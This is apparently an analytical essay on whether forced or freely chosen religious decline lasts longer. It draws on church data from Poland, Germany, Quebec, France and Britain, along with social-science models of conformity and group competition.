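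Poles no longer keep up church ceremonies as consistently as they keep calling themselves Catholic. According to Notes from Poland's *Majority of marriage ceremonies in Poland non-Catholic for first time on record* (2026), Catholic ceremonies fell from 71 percent of Polish weddings in 2015 to 47 percent in 2025, though parents still have most newborn children baptized. Quebec's Catholics also kept calling themselves Catholic long after they stopped going to Mass, and then many stopped within a decade.

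### Why Poles stopped going to Mass

The Polish Church may have lost worshippers because it was no longer a center of opposition. Under communism, a Pole could show disapproval of the government by going to Mass. After 1989 the same person could vote, join a party or start a newspaper, so they had one less reason to go.

The idea that people went to Mass partly as a protest fits the peak in attendance under martial law and the drop of almost 7 points between 1987 and 1989, when the regime was losing power. It fits the later decline less well. If people had been attending for political reasons, most of them should have stopped by the early 1990s, but attendance then held steady for more than a decade. Protest could explain the later decline only if parents who had attended partly for that reason passed on little faith to their children.

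The communion figures can't be used to work out how many churchgoers in 1980 came for political reasons. About 15 percent of the people at Mass took communion in 1980 and about half did in 2024, which could be because the less devout had left. But communion also became much more common between 1990 and 2003, when attendance fell only slightly, so customs must have changed among people who kept going.

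Other explanations concern the Church's conduct once it was free. Clerical Whispers' *Trust in Church collapses in Poland* (2025) reports a poll showing that trust in the Church fell from 58 percent in 2016 to 35 percent in 2025. Commentators blamed the bishops' handling of sexual abuse, their involvement in politics and their apparent preoccupation with money. These complaints could have sped up the recent decline in attendance. But attendance had already fallen to 41 percent by 2010, so a loss of trust since 2016 can't have started the decline.

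CBOS found that Poles who have left the Church mainly mention indifference, loss of interest or feeling no need for religion. Criticism of the Church comes second, including of its politics, hypocrisy and outdated message. Abuse scandals and the pandemic are not among the main reasons they give. People may not know exactly why they drifted away, but these answers suggest that they no longer want to attend.

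Growing prosperity could explain the indifference. Religious practice has fallen fastest among the youngest adults, the better educated and people in large cities. In CBOS's 2024 survey, 20 percent of people in cities of at least half a million belonged to no denomination, while every farmer in the sample was Catholic. In ISKK's count for 2024, 62 percent of Catholics attended Mass in the largely rural diocese of Tarnów, compared with 20 percent in the diocese of Warsaw.

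Wealth can't be the only explanation, because the lowest rate, under 18 percent, was in Koszalin-Kołobrzeg, a Baltic diocese much poorer than Warsaw. Poland took that area from Germany in 1945 and resettled it, so its parishes lack the long-established village life that Pollack thinks protected the Church elsewhere in the country.

### East and West Germany

When Germany was divided in 1949, almost everyone in both parts belonged to a church. According to Pollack, 94 percent of people in the East were Protestant or Catholic in 1946, and the West German census of 1950 put the share there at about 96 percent. By 1990 only 31 percent of East Germans still belonged to either church, while the share in the West was about 85 percent in the 1987 census. Membership fell by about 1.4 percentage points a year in the East and 0.3 in the West. In Germany, religion declined much faster by force than by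 choice, the reverse of what happened in Poland.

Religion in East Germany did not recover after the coercion ended. Meulemann found that belief in God did not rise there in the 1990s. Church attendance generally did not rise in the Catholic and Protestant countries of the former communist bloc either. Most East Germans did not want to return to church, although churches were open and the much richer western churches could help them.

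The West has meanwhile become less religious, moving closer to the East. In 2022 slightly less than half of all Germans belonged to the Protestant or Catholic church, and about a fifth of the population lives in the former East or Berlin. Even if none of that fifth had been church members, at most about 60 percent of people in the West could have been, down at least 25 points since 1987. Attendance has fallen further. Barro and colleagues estimate that monthly attendance across Germany, where westerners are the large majority, fell from 80 percent in 1920 to 30 percent in 2010.

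*Can the State Accelerate the Secular Transition?* (Stolz, Pollack and De Graaf, 2020) traces the East's losses to state pressure, which made people leave the churches and stop raising their children religiously. Those children had no faith to return to in 1990. Rejoining was also harder than in Russia, where people could simply start calling themselves Orthodox, because membership of a German church is a formal status with obligations, including a church tax. A religion may also be unable to recover once the number of people practicing it falls below some threshold.

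### How alike were the two Germanies?

Communist rule cannot be assumed to explain every later difference between East and West Germany, because the two were already different in 1949. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that many social and economic differences followed the line of the future border before the Second World War. The war and the occupying armies then affected the two sides differently. About a fifth of the East's population also fled to the West before the East German government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who left differed from those who stayed.

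The departures by themselves did little to reduce the share of East Germans who belonged to a church. If 94 of every 100 East Germans were members and 20 members left the country, 74 of the remaining 80, or about 93 percent, would still belong. The actual share in 1990 was 31 percent. The indirect effect could have been larger if the people who fled included many pastors, active parishioners and devout parents, whose example would have kept others in the churches.

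Differences between East and West from before 1945 are harder to rule out. Church membership was almost equal at the start, but membership is usually the last part of religion to decline. People in the East may already have attended church less and cared less about religion. If so, religion there was already weaker than membership suggested when the state began to suppress it. The East was also overwhelmingly Protestant, while the West had nearly as many Catholics as Protestants. Pollack found that Protestant churches generally lost more members under communism than the Catholic Church, which had a strict hierarchy and a headquarters in Rome, outside communist control.

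### What would have happened without communism?

Poland's experience supports the claim that religion can decline by choice where coercion failed to weaken it. After about four decades of communist rule, young Poles were as observant as their elders, but after three decades of freedom they were less so. It is too early to tell from Poland whether chosen declines last, because most of the fall in attendance happened in about the last twenty years, and attendance has risen slightly since 2021. A recovery may become harder if the Church runs short of priests. The number of men training for the diocesan priesthood halved between 2018 and 2024, from 1,985 to 984.

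Researchers also cannot use Poland to separate the effect of choice from everything else that came with it, such as higher incomes and a Church with political influence. Communism may even have delayed the decline by giving Poles a political reason to attend church. Without it, Polish churches might have started to empty in the 1970s, as Spain's did. If so, free choice looks more powerful than coercion partly because the decline was already overdue.

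East Germany shows that a forced religious decline can last more than thirty years after the coercion ends. But nobody can say exactly how much of the religious gap between East and West Germany was due to coercion. Comparing East Germany with Poland doesn't answer this, because East Germany had both harsher repression and a weaker church, and either could explain why religion fell so much further there.

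The decline in the West also makes it less certain how much communism changed in the long run. If church membership there keeps falling at its post-1987 rate, it will reach the East's 1990 level within about forty years. Communist rule would then have brought the East to that level several decades early, and East Germans might eventually have reached it anyway.

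## Why might chosen change outlast forced change?

Attendance figures can't show what East Germans would have done without communism. Another approach is to ask why it would matter whether someone left a church willingly. Economists, psychologists and anthropologists have described several relevant mechanisms, mostly while studying subjects other than religion. Only some of these mechanisms would make chosen change last longer.

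### Faith and doubt that people hide

Kuran's theory of preference falsification began as an explanation of why revolutions surprise almost everyone. Kuran (1989) recounts in *Sparks and prairie fires* that a CIA study found the Shah of Iran secure in September 1977, 16 months before he went into exile. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran argues that people who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which makes the opposition look weaker still.

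In Kuran's model, each person weighs reputation against integrity. People gain socially by taking the same public position as many others, and they suffer when they profess something they don't believe. His cases are political, but the reasoning carries over to churchgoing. Let S be the share of her neighbors whom a woman expects to see in church, and let x, between 0 and 1, be how strongly she privately favors going. She goes if

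F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the social reward for going to church, which grows with the number of people who go, and f is the social reward for staying away, which grows with the number who stay away. N is the comfort a person gets from acting on her own view. A state that punishes churchgoers makes staying away more attractive, which raises her threshold, the number of people she must see in church before she will join them.

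In a hypothetical village of ten people under enforced atheism, seven would like to go to church and three would not. The boldest of the seven will go if one other person is already there, the next boldest if two are, and so on up to the most timid, who needs seven. Nobody will go first, so the church stays empty. Then the state stops punishing churchgoers, and each of the seven needs one companion fewer. The boldest now goes alone, the second follows, then the third, until all seven attend, even though nobody's faith has changed.

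In a hypothetical village of ten people, employers and neighbors punish anyone who misses church. Only three people want to go. The other seven would rather stay home, but the first will do so only after one other person does, the second only after two others do, and so on up to seven, so all ten attend. When the penalties ease, each of the seven needs to see one fewer person stay home. The first then stops attending, and the other six follow one after another.

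| What the village enforced | Want to attend | Attend under pressure | Attend afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Churchgoing | 3 | 10 | 3 |

The same mechanism can therefore produce a religious revival in one place and a collapse of attendance in another. Quebec may have resembled the second village to the extent that social pressure filled its churches. In both villages, people end up doing what they privately wanted to do, so they have no reason to change again. The theory therefore implies that any change lasts if people privately agree with it, whether or not they started it themselves.

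The size of a revival is also a poor guide to how many people want one. Suppose that in the first village, after the penalties end, the second-boldest believer needs two companions instead of one. The revival then stops at one worshipper, although seven people still want to attend. Kuran's own numerical cases have similar tipping points. In one, the opposition fades away if people expect it to have less than 20 percent support, and wins everyone over if they expect more.

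Hidden preferences explain the politics of 1989 better than they explain the religious record. *Now out of Never*, which Kuran first published in 1991, argues that East Europeans had concealed their dislike of communist rule so thoroughly that they misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising. If people had also been hiding their faith, adults of all ages should have returned to religion within a few years. The sharp rise in Russians who called themselves Orthodox looks at least partly like that, but adult attendance at services in the former communist countries hardly rose. Either few people had secretly wanted to attend every month, or the revival stalled because too few people joined early.

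The theory also does not explain how private preferences form, because Kuran's 1989 model takes them as given. Over a long period, however, they can change. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a teaching page on Kuran's later work, explains that private opinion eventually turns against ideas that people cannot voice, because someone who has never heard an idea may never think of it. The longer a state silences believers, then, the less hidden faith will remain to resurface when the state stops.

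### When conformity becomes belief

In *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, the psychologist Kelman (1953) tested when people who conform outwardly also change their minds. He studied 246 seventh graders in New Haven, Connecticut, using comic books because the children had firm opinions about them. Most children of that age preferred superhero stories to jungle stories such as Tarzan. An experimenter argued in class that jungle stories were better reading for younger children, then asked the students to write short essays on the question. Just before this, all the children had heard that a publisher would give a copy of *Huckleberry Finn* to anyone who wrote in favor of superheroes. Some classes were also told of a reward for favoring jungle stories.

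| Reward for favoring jungle stories | Wrote entirely in favor of them | Later change in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0.73 |
| Film passes for a few children in the class, but no book | 68% | 4.52 |
| Film passes for everyone, and the book too | 80% | 2.56 |

The last column comes from questionnaires that the children filled in shortly before the lesson and again a week later. A different adult ran those sessions and did not mention the essays or the prizes. The certain reward produced the most conformity, but the uncertain one changed more minds. Kelman thought this depended on what the children told themselves as they wrote. Children who gave up a free book for a slim chance of seeing a film probably needed some reason to prefer jungle stories, unlike children who could collect both prizes.

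The effect was small, since a change of 4.52 is less than half a step on each of twelve five-step ratings. A gap as large as the one between the two reward groups would arise by chance almost 7 percent of the time, which is just short of the usual standard of evidence. The gap became clearer when Kelman adjusted for how many children in each group had conformed. Among those who wrote entirely in favor of jungle stories, ratings moved by 5.5 points when the reward was uncertain and 3.8 when it was certain.

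Kelman later developed a broader theory of social influence, which he summarizes in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). People comply to gain a reward or avoid a punishment, and they stop when the reward or punishment ends. They internalize an idea when it fits their own values, and they keep it even when no one is watching. In identification, which falls between the two, people adopt a view because it ties them to a person or group, and they hold it for as long as that tie matters to them.

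If communist governments obtained mostly compliance, while people in the West internalized their indifference to religion, the Western decline should last longer. But willing change isn't always internalized. A Quebecer who gave up Mass because her friends had may have been identifying with them, and different friends could have drawn her back. Communist states also didn't rely only on rewards and punishments. Their schools spent years teaching children arguments for atheism, which is much closer to what Kelman thought would change minds. The classroom experiment lasted only a few days and used prizes, so it can't show how years of atheist schooling or the threat of Soviet prison compare with free choice.

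Force can also provoke resistance. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who lose a freedom, or see it threatened, feel a drive to restore it, which psychologists call reactance. *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* traces the idea through social psychology, clinical psychology and communication research. In laboratory experiments on consumer choice, people became more likely to pick the best option after an expert advised them against it.

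Those people could restore their freedom just by picking the option they wanted, which a believer under Stalin could not do. *New Directions in Reactance Research* discusses a proposal by Wright, Agatarap and Mlynski (2015) that reactance makes people willing to work for a lost freedom, but that whether they act depends on what restoring it would take. People can also react in the opposite way: according to the encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory*, research on cognitive dissonance suggests that they think less of things they cannot have, as in the fable of the sour grapes. A ban could therefore make religion either more or less attractive.

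Even when a ban provokes defiance, the defiance should be strongest while the ban is in force. Reactance could help explain why so many Poles went to Mass under martial law, but it gives no reason to expect more of them to go after 1989, when nobody was threatening their freedom to do so. People born decades into a ban may feel little reactance, because they never had the freedom it took away. The theory is therefore better at explaining why coercion sometimes fails than why religion would return afterward.

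### What parents show their children

Conformity and defiance both concern people who knew religion before anyone suppressed it. Over several generations, what children learn matters more. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich introduced the idea of credibility-enhancing displays, the costly actions that make parents' words convincing. Stolz and colleagues note that such displays should matter especially for religion, because gods are invisible. A child can taste a mushroom that her father calls safe, but she can't check what he says about heaven, so she must judge by whether he acts as if he believes it.

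Actions are more convincing evidence of belief when they require sacrifice. A son learns little about his mother's faith from seeing her at Mass if she would lose her job for missing it, but he learns a great deal if she would lose her job for attending. By this logic, a church that everyone feels obliged to attend may pass on less belief than one would expect from its attendance, and a persecuted church may pass on more belief per family, though through far fewer families.

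Suppose only 20 percent of parents practice a religion in each of two countries, in one because the police suppress it and in the other because most people are indifferent to it. If half of the children of practicing parents take up the religion and 5 percent of other children do, then 14 of every 100 children in either country will practice: 10 of the 20 with practicing parents and 4 of the other 80. Religion keeps declining in both countries, even if the police stop suppressing it before the children grow up.

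The two countries can still differ in what the other 80 percent of parents do at home. In the country with the police, some of them may pray behind closed curtains and explain to their children why they must not mention it. Doing so is also risky. If it raises the share of their children who take up the religion from 5 to 20 percent, 26 of the 100 children will practice, and religion begins to recover. On this account, forced decline is easier to reverse only while enough parents keep the faith at home. A generation that grows up without religion even at home, as many East Germans did, has no more faith to pass on than people whose parents lost interest.

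### Religion as one of two competing groups

Abrams, Yaple and Wiener (2010), in *A mathematical model of social group competition*, treat religious and unaffiliated people as two groups that compete for members. A group attracts more people the larger it is and the more they think they would gain by joining. In the paper, x is the unaffiliated share of the population, but the equation is symmetrical, so x can equally stand for the religious share. If u is the relative appeal of religion, from 0 to 1, then

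dx/dt = c·(1 − x)·xᵃ·u − c·x·(1 − x)ᵃ·(1 − u)

The left side is how fast the religious share changes. On the right, the first term is the flow of people joining a religion and the second is the flow of people leaving. The constant c sets the pace, and the exponent a determines how much a group's size matters. When a is 1, the equation simplifies to

dx/dt = c·x(1 − x)(2u − 1)

Religion then grows if u is above one half and shrinks if u is below it, however many believers there are at the start.

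Abrams and colleagues fitted the model to 85 census series from nine countries, including Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic. It fitted best with *a* close to 1 and *c* around 0.2. For the Netherlands, it predicted that nearly 70 percent of people would have no religion by the middle of this century. That forecast has held up fairly well so far. About 45 percent of Dutch people had no religion in 2010. Starting from that figure, the model with its published settings predicts 54 percent by 2025, and the actual figure was 58 percent. However, the model covers only belonging, and many processes that start slowly, speed up and level off would produce a similar curve.

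Abrams and colleagues hold u constant, though they accept that it may sometimes change abruptly. Letting u change is a simple way to add coercion to the model. Suppose that in two countries c is 0.1, 90 percent of people are religious, and u falls to 0.3. In the first country, u falls because of persecution, then rises to 0.6 when the persecution ends after 45 years. In the second, u falls because people find other things more rewarding, and it stays at 0.3.

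| | At the start | After 45 years | After 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persecution ends, u rises to 0.6 | 90% | 60% | 73% |
| Nothing ends, u stays at 0.3 | 90% | 60% | 31% |

The first country seems to have had a partial revival and the second an irreversible decline. But religion in the first would need 90 years to return to 90 percent, twice as long as it took to fall, because u is now half as far above one half as it used to be below. Russia and its neighbors have had about 35 years, so on these assumptions a recovery there could be real but far from complete.

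The result changes if size matters more. When a is 2, the equation becomes

dx/dt = c·x(1 − x)(x − (1 − u))

and religion grows only if its share is above 1 − u. If u is 0.6, the tipping point is 0.4. A country in which force has left 45 percent of people religious will recover when the force ends. One in which it has left 35 percent will keep losing believers, even though religion is now the more appealing option in both. Similar tipping points could arise wherever popularity feeds on itself, including in feedback between AI systems and their users.

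A high value of a also protects a large majority. A religion with 90 percent of the population would shrink only if u fell below 0.1, so the pressure that worked in the earlier example, with u at 0.3, would have no lasting effect. This somewhat resembles Poland, where moderate repression barely weakened a dominant church, while harsher repression could explain why religion in East Germany fell too far to recover. But the model fits the censuses best when a is near 1, where no such tipping point exists. Most of those censuses come from countries that secularized freely, so they aren't a good test of what happens after force.

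Models of this kind can also fit a decline so far without reliably predicting whether religion will vanish or settle at a stable minority. With a equal to 1, the less appealing group always dies out. Abrams and colleagues found that splitting the population into two cliques, with 100 times as many ties inside each clique as between them, only delayed this outcome. Breslavsky (2011), in *An improved mathematical model of social group competition*, assumed instead that members of a small group do more for each other than members of a large one. Two versions of this model fitted the same Dutch data about as well, but in them religion leveled off at about 27 or 15 percent instead of disappearing.

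Crokidakis (2024), in *Nonequilibrium phase transitions and absorbing states in a model for the dynamics of religious affiliation*, adds a middle group of people who belong to a religion without being committed to it. Committed people can drift into this group on their own, but only contact with committed people brings anyone back. If committed people lose interest at a higher rate than they convert the unaffiliated, eventually only the unaffiliated remain. Religion then cannot recover even if the rate of loss later falls, because nobody is left to convert others. The model formalizes the case where the means of going back are gone, although a real country could still receive missionaries or immigrants.

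Crokidakis fitted the model to Presbyterian membership in Northern Ireland from 1951 to 2011 and found a loss rate of 0.043, just under the critical value of 0.047. The fit adjusts four rates to match seven data points, so a difference of 0.004 is weak evidence of how close the church is to the point of no return.

### Causes that are still at work

In the example with persecution, the religious share ended at 73 percent in one country and 31 percent in the other, only because the later value of u differed. The equation has no term for whether people left religion willingly, so willingness can't explain why religion rebounded in one country while the decline lasted in the other.

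The main objection to the idea that chosen change lasts because people chose it is that voluntary declines may last longer simply because their causes continue. In Quebec and Western Europe, the likely causes are still operating. Public hospitals and schools remain open, most people are fairly secure, and parents who don't practice are raising children who won't. In the communist countries, the police pressure and career penalties ended.

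The objection also makes the forced cases harder to interpret. Former communist countries lost their antireligious police just as the ordinary causes of Western decline grew stronger there, including consumer goods, open media and, in East Germany, a rich welfare state. Suppose u in the first country had risen only to 0.45 when persecution ended. Religion would have fallen from 60 to about 52 percent over the next 30 years. An observer might conclude that persecution had done permanent damage, even though religion was declining for the same reasons as in the West.

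Separating the two explanations takes evidence in which the cause and the willingness do not change together.

| Evidence | If willingness makes change last | If a continuing cause does |
|---|---|---|
| The causes of a chosen decline go away for decades | Religion stays low | Religion recovers |
| Two regions have equally few believers and similar conditions today, but only one secularized by force | Religion recovers more in the region where force was used | Both regions change alike |
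| People who stopped practicing by choice move to a place where churchgoing is rewarding | Most still stay away | Many start going again |

Wars and depressions are too short to provide the first kind of evidence. Barro and colleagues found small rises in attendance after these crises, which could suggest that chosen decline resists reversal, but we would expect a small response to a short crisis under either explanation. In the model, raising u from 0.3 to 0.6 for five years lifts a religious share of 60 percent by only about 2 points, even though the decline would be fully reversible if the change lasted.

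The regional comparison is hard to carry out because regions differ in more than their history. Those that suffered more repression often had weaker churches already, and researchers would need to match levels of belief and practice as well as incomes and laws. They could also survey people who don't attend services, asking whether they would like to and what keeps them away. If force leaves unmet demand, more people in the formerly repressed region should want services they can't find or don't feel able to attend. Migrants would be easier to study, since they change their surroundings and keep their past. But people who want a religious life may choose to move to religious places, so a fair comparison would need people who moved for another reason, such as a company transfer.

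Kelman's experiment comes closest to the right design, though on a tiny scale. The school's classes received different incentives, but by the second questionnaire no class could still win a prize. The children who had faced weaker pressure kept more of their new opinion. This is some evidence that willingness itself matters, but only over a few days and for opinions about comic books.

Willingness could also help a decline last by keeping its causes in place. People who resent a coercive state try to end it, and sooner or later they may succeed. People who are content without religion have no reason to close public hospitals or reopen church schools, and they vote accordingly. Tremblay-Auger argues something close to this about Quebec. If so, the objection is right that the decline lasts because its causes do, but the causes last partly because people like the results. We could test whether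 the decline can outlast its causes in a country that lost its prosperity or its welfare state against its people's wishes, for a generation or more.

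## Has a freely chosen decline ever been reversed?

No Western country has gone through that test since its churches emptied, but Quebec has an older case. In the 1830s, many Catholics around Montreal did not take communion even once a year, and by the 1880s nearly all of them did. If they had drifted away by choice, at least one freely chosen decline has been reversed.

### Quebec's revival after 1840

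The Church expected everyone old enough to take communion to do so at Easter, and parish priests counted the people who did not. Rousseau (1995), in *À propos du « réveil religieux » dans le Québec du XIXe siècle*, compared these counts for 14 parishes in southwestern Quebec between 1836 and 1840. The share who missed Easter communion ranged from 7 percent in Saint-Ours to 62 percent in Notre-Dame, Montreal's main parish. The parish average was 31 percent, but Notre-Dame had almost half of all the people old enough to take communion, so the overall share was 46 percent.

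Ignace Bourget, the bishop of Montreal, gave Rome a much lower figure in 1841. He reported that 13,726 of the diocese's 115,071 communicants, or 12 percent, had missed Easter communion (Pouliot 1962, *Impulsion donnée par Mgr Bourget à la pratique religieuse*). This is hard to believe, because Rousseau's 14 parishes alone had 15,236 absentees a year or more earlier. Communions at Notre-Dame did rise by half after a preaching campaign (Rousseau 1986, *Les missions populaires de 1840-42*). But even allowing for that rise, the other 90 or so parishes would have had only about 1,600 absentees in total.

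| Date | Coverage | Missed Easter communion |
|---|---|---|
| 1836–40 | 14 parishes (Rousseau) | 31% (46% of all communicants) |
| 1841 | Whole diocese (Pouliot) | 12% |
| 1855 | Parishes with records (Rousseau) | 12% |
| Early 1860s | Parishes with records (Rousseau) | 17% |
| 1881 | Parishes with records (Rousseau) | 4.5% |

Different parishes left records at different dates, so the smaller changes may mean little. But the overall change is too large to explain that way, because the average in 1881 was lower than the figure for even the most observant of the 14 parishes forty years earlier.

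The recovery began with missions, parish retreats lasting from a few days to several weeks. Bourget recruited Bishop Forbin-Janson, a French preacher who had lost his diocese after the revolution of 1830. Sermons and theatrical ceremonies made people feel the weight of their sins, and a team of visiting priests then heard their confessions. Forbin-Janson's mission filled Notre-Dame twice a day from December 13, 1840 to January 21, 1841. He wrote that in the countryside, people who could not get inside climbed piles of snow to listen at the windows. By September 1842 the missions had reached at least 42 of the diocese's 105 parishes and, by Rousseau's estimate, about 100,000 people.

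The enthusiasm often faded. In six of the ten other parishes with counts taken after a mission, between 31 and 67 percent of communicants still stayed away at Easter. Four years after an apparently successful mission in Sainte-Scholastique, the parish priest complained that people wept, made promises and soon went back to what they had been.

Bourget also built institutions that lasted longer. He brought the Oblates, an order that specialized in missions, from France in 1841 and the Jesuits in 1842. Between 1843 and 1850 he founded four orders of nuns for charity and teaching. The average parish had less than one religious association before 1840 and between three and five in the decades after. From 1820 to 1839 the number of people entering convents or the priesthood stagnated while the population grew quickly. The number of entrants then rose for a generation from 1840.

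### Popular awakening or clerical control?

Rousseau calls this a religious awakening. Armed rebellions had failed in 1837–38, after years of economic and political trouble. In his account, religion gave people who had lost confidence in the future a new way to make sense of their lives. The historian René Hardy instead describes a slow process in which the clergy used sermons, catechism classes and parish associations to teach people to follow the Church's rules (reviewed in Turgeon 2014, *La littérature normative est-elle un frein à l'analyse des transformations socioreligieuses ?*). Hardy considers the missions spectacular but says nobody can demonstrate that they had lasting effects.

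The timing supports Rousseau for the early years. Ordinations began to rise only in 1845, and the number of Catholics per priest did not start to fall until the early 1860s, so a larger clergy can't have started the recovery. It could have completed the recovery, because the share of Catholics missing Easter communion fell from 17 percent to under 5 percent after the early 1860s. Rousseau also rejects the idea that women entered convents mainly to avoid marriage. Women could have done so in 1830 too, but few did.

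A third historian, Christine Hudon, questions what the communion counts measure. Before the 1840s, Quebec priests often delayed absolution, the forgiveness that follows confession, until they were sure a person had repented. Nobody could take communion without absolution. Seminaries then began to teach the milder approach of the theologian Alphonsus Liguori, and the priests they trained gave absolution sooner and encouraged more frequent communion. Easter communion could therefore have risen without anyone becoming more devout.

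Bourget's figures for 1841 fit Hudon's argument, if the errors in them were similar for confession and communion. Only 7,177 people had failed to confess, so nearly half of those who missed communion had been to confession. The missions also made absolution easier, because Rome had allowed the visiting priests to forgive some sins that normally only a bishop or the pope could forgive. This may explain part of the jump at Notre-Dame, but it does not explain why more people wanted to become priests and nuns.

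Hudon also doubts that a decline came before the revival. In the 1820s, parents had almost all babies baptized by the day after birth, which hardly suggests indifference. Rousseau concedes that nobody knows whether the low rates of the 1830s were new.

If religious practice had fallen in Quebec, a shortage of priests and political conflict were part of the reason, and people had not simply chosen to give it up. Quebec had 163 priests in 1760 but only 103 thirty years later, for 133 parishes, according to *Un siècle de changement religieux*. The previous bishop of Montreal had also condemned an uprising and denied church burial to rebels who died fighting. In three parishes deeply involved in the uprising, about half the communicants missed Easter communion. Some may have been angry at the Church or unwilling to confess rebellion as a sin.

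The revival is therefore good evidence that religious practice can rise within a generation when people still identify with the Church and the obstacles are too few priests, strict confessors and a political quarrel. It is much weaker evidence that people who have lost interest will return. In 1980, as in the 1830s, most people in Quebec still called themselves Catholic but far fewer practiced, yet no revival followed. One likely reason is that the Church was expanding into schools, hospitals and poor relief in the 1840s, while the state provided all three by 1980.

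Rousseau thought the collapse of the 1960s made his account of a rapid revival more plausible. If Quebecers could abandon their Catholicism in less than a generation, he reasoned, their ancestors might have built it up as quickly. Tremblay-Auger's feedback theory would also allow a rapid revival, but only after a large shock.

### Newcomers in Quebec's parishes

Cardinal Gérald Lacroix, the archbishop of Quebec, believes a renewal has begun. In The Catholic Register's *Quebec Church shows signs of rebound*, from October 2026, he describes young people, couples and families joining parishes whose elderly members had expected to be the last. The article also cites Quebec's religious heritage council, which listed 2,751 places of worship of all denominations in 2003. About 965 of them, or 35 percent, have since closed or changed hands or use. The council expects closures to accelerate as repair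 costs rise and attendance keeps falling. In the Pontiac region of western Quebec, ten parishes were due to suspend Sunday Mass, and two priests now serve 14 parishes.

The closures don't prove Lacroix wrong. A church usually closes after decades of decline, so closures can continue for years after attendance has started to rise. Closures could also make the remaining churches look fuller, because people from a closed parish have to worship elsewhere.

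Immigration is a greater difficulty. Lacroix credits some of the growth to Catholics from Africa, South America and the Philippines. A woman who went to Mass every Sunday in Manila and still does in Quebec City adds to attendance, but she never left the Church, so she has not returned to it. Suppose a parish of 100 worshippers loses 20 to old age and gains 30 immigrants and 5 young Quebecers whose parents never practiced. Attendance rises 15 percent, but it would have fallen 15 percent without the immigrants.

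To tell the two apart, parishes would need to ask newcomers where they grew up and whether they had practiced before. Even the five young Quebecers would be converts rather than people returning to the church. Immigrants could still help start a revival among people born in Quebec by keeping churches open and lively enough to join.

### Adult baptisms in France

Adults who ask for baptism are better evidence of change because they can't be continuing a Catholic practice from another country. According to the French bishops' yearly survey, *Enquête “Catéchuménat 2026” sur les baptisés de Pâques* (2026), 13,234 adults were to receive baptism at Easter 2026, more than three times as many as in 2022. Adult confirmations have also risen. Most adults who ask for confirmation received baptism as children and then never learned the faith or stopped practicing, so they are the closest to returning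 Catholics.

| Year | Adult baptisms | Adult confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4,468 | 4,221 |
| 2021 | 3,639 | 4,380 |
| 2022 | 4,278 | 4,036 |
| 2023 | 5,463 | 6,889 |
| 2024 | 7,135 | 9,427 |
| 2025 | 10,384 | 11,218 |
| 2026 | 13,234 | – |

The bishops also counted 8,152 baptisms of teenagers in 2026, but the number of dioceses reporting them has more than doubled since the late 2010s, so some of the increase in teenage baptisms comes from better counting. Among the adults, 82 percent were 40 or younger. About 45 percent came from a Christian background, and about as many had either no religious background or an unknown one. When the bishops surveyed 1,450 people preparing for baptism, 40 percent said that an ordeal such as illness or bereavement had started their search. Only 11 percent mentioned Christian influencers on social media.

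Many of the newly baptized seem to keep attending Mass. Of 850 who answered questions about life after baptism, 49 percent said they went every Sunday and 17 percent said they went several times a week. The published answers add up to 110 percent, presumably because some people chose more than one, so between 49 and 66 percent reported attending at least weekly. Only 8 percent said they had dropped out of parish life, but the true share is probably higher because people who have left a church are the least likely to fill in its questionnaire.

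*A baptismal renewal in French Catholicism?* (Religion Watch, 2026) reports that the historian Guillaume Cuchet urges caution about the trend. He thinks the pandemic may have set it off by making people think about essentials, and he points out that French Catholicism has had rebounds before.

### How many converts would a rebound take?

Infant baptisms in France fell from about 380,000 in 2000 to about 150,000 in 2024, according to Leduc (2026) in *Catholicisme en France 2026*. Part of this drop comes from a fall in births. The 13,234 adults baptized in 2026 offset 6 percent of the 230,000 drop, or 9 percent with teenagers included.

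This comparison slightly understates the importance of the converts, because an adult who spends months preparing for baptism is much more likely to attend Mass afterward than someone baptized as a baby because their parents wanted a family celebration. Attendance is therefore the better test. Leduc cites 2025 polling by the French firm Ifop, which found that 5 to 5.5 percent of French people attended monthly and only 1.5 to 2 percent went every Sunday.

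France has roughly 55 million adults, so raising Sunday attendance by one percentage point would require 550,000 new weekly worshippers, which would take decades at the current pace.

| Who starts attending weekly | New worshippers a year | Years to gain one point |
|---|---|---|
| Half of newly baptized adults | 6,500 | 85 |
| Two thirds of newly baptized adults | 8,700 | 63 |
| All newly baptized adults | 13,200 | 42 |
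| All newly baptized and newly confirmed adults | 24,500 | 22 |

Even these figures assume that no existing worshipper dies or stops going. If 2 percent of adults attend every Sunday, that is 1.1 million people, many of them old. If 3 percent of them die or stop attending each year, the Church would need 33,000 new worshippers a year to stay level, more than all the adults in the last row of the table. Some of the new worshippers will be children from practicing families.

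The French increase is therefore not yet a rebound, because it is too small to show in the whole population, but it could become one if the growth continued. Adult baptisms rose by 27 percent from 2025 to 2026. At that rate, they would reach about 150,000 a year by 2036, matching the number of infant baptisms in 2024, and would total more than 550,000 since 2026. Few trends grow that fast for ten years, but a projection from the flat figures of 2016 to 2022 would have missed the present rise.

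### Britain's "Quiet Revival"

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, which reported that churchgoing was growing among young people in England and Wales, especially men. The finding depended on a 2024 survey by the polling company YouGov, which seemed to show a rise large enough to be visible in the population as a whole (Evangelicals Now, *YouGov*, 2026).

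That survey had about 13,000 respondents, but they came from an opt-in panel, which people join by responding to advertisements or mailing lists. In a random-sample survey, researchers choose whom to approach by chance. If the people who volunteer for a panel differ from the population being studied, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

False answers especially distort surveys of rare behavior. If 6 percent of young adults actually go to church, and one respondent in ten is a fraud who clicks at random, half of the frauds will claim to go and the survey will report 10.4 percent. If an earlier survey had no frauds, churchgoing will seem to have risen by nearly three quarters when it hasn't changed.

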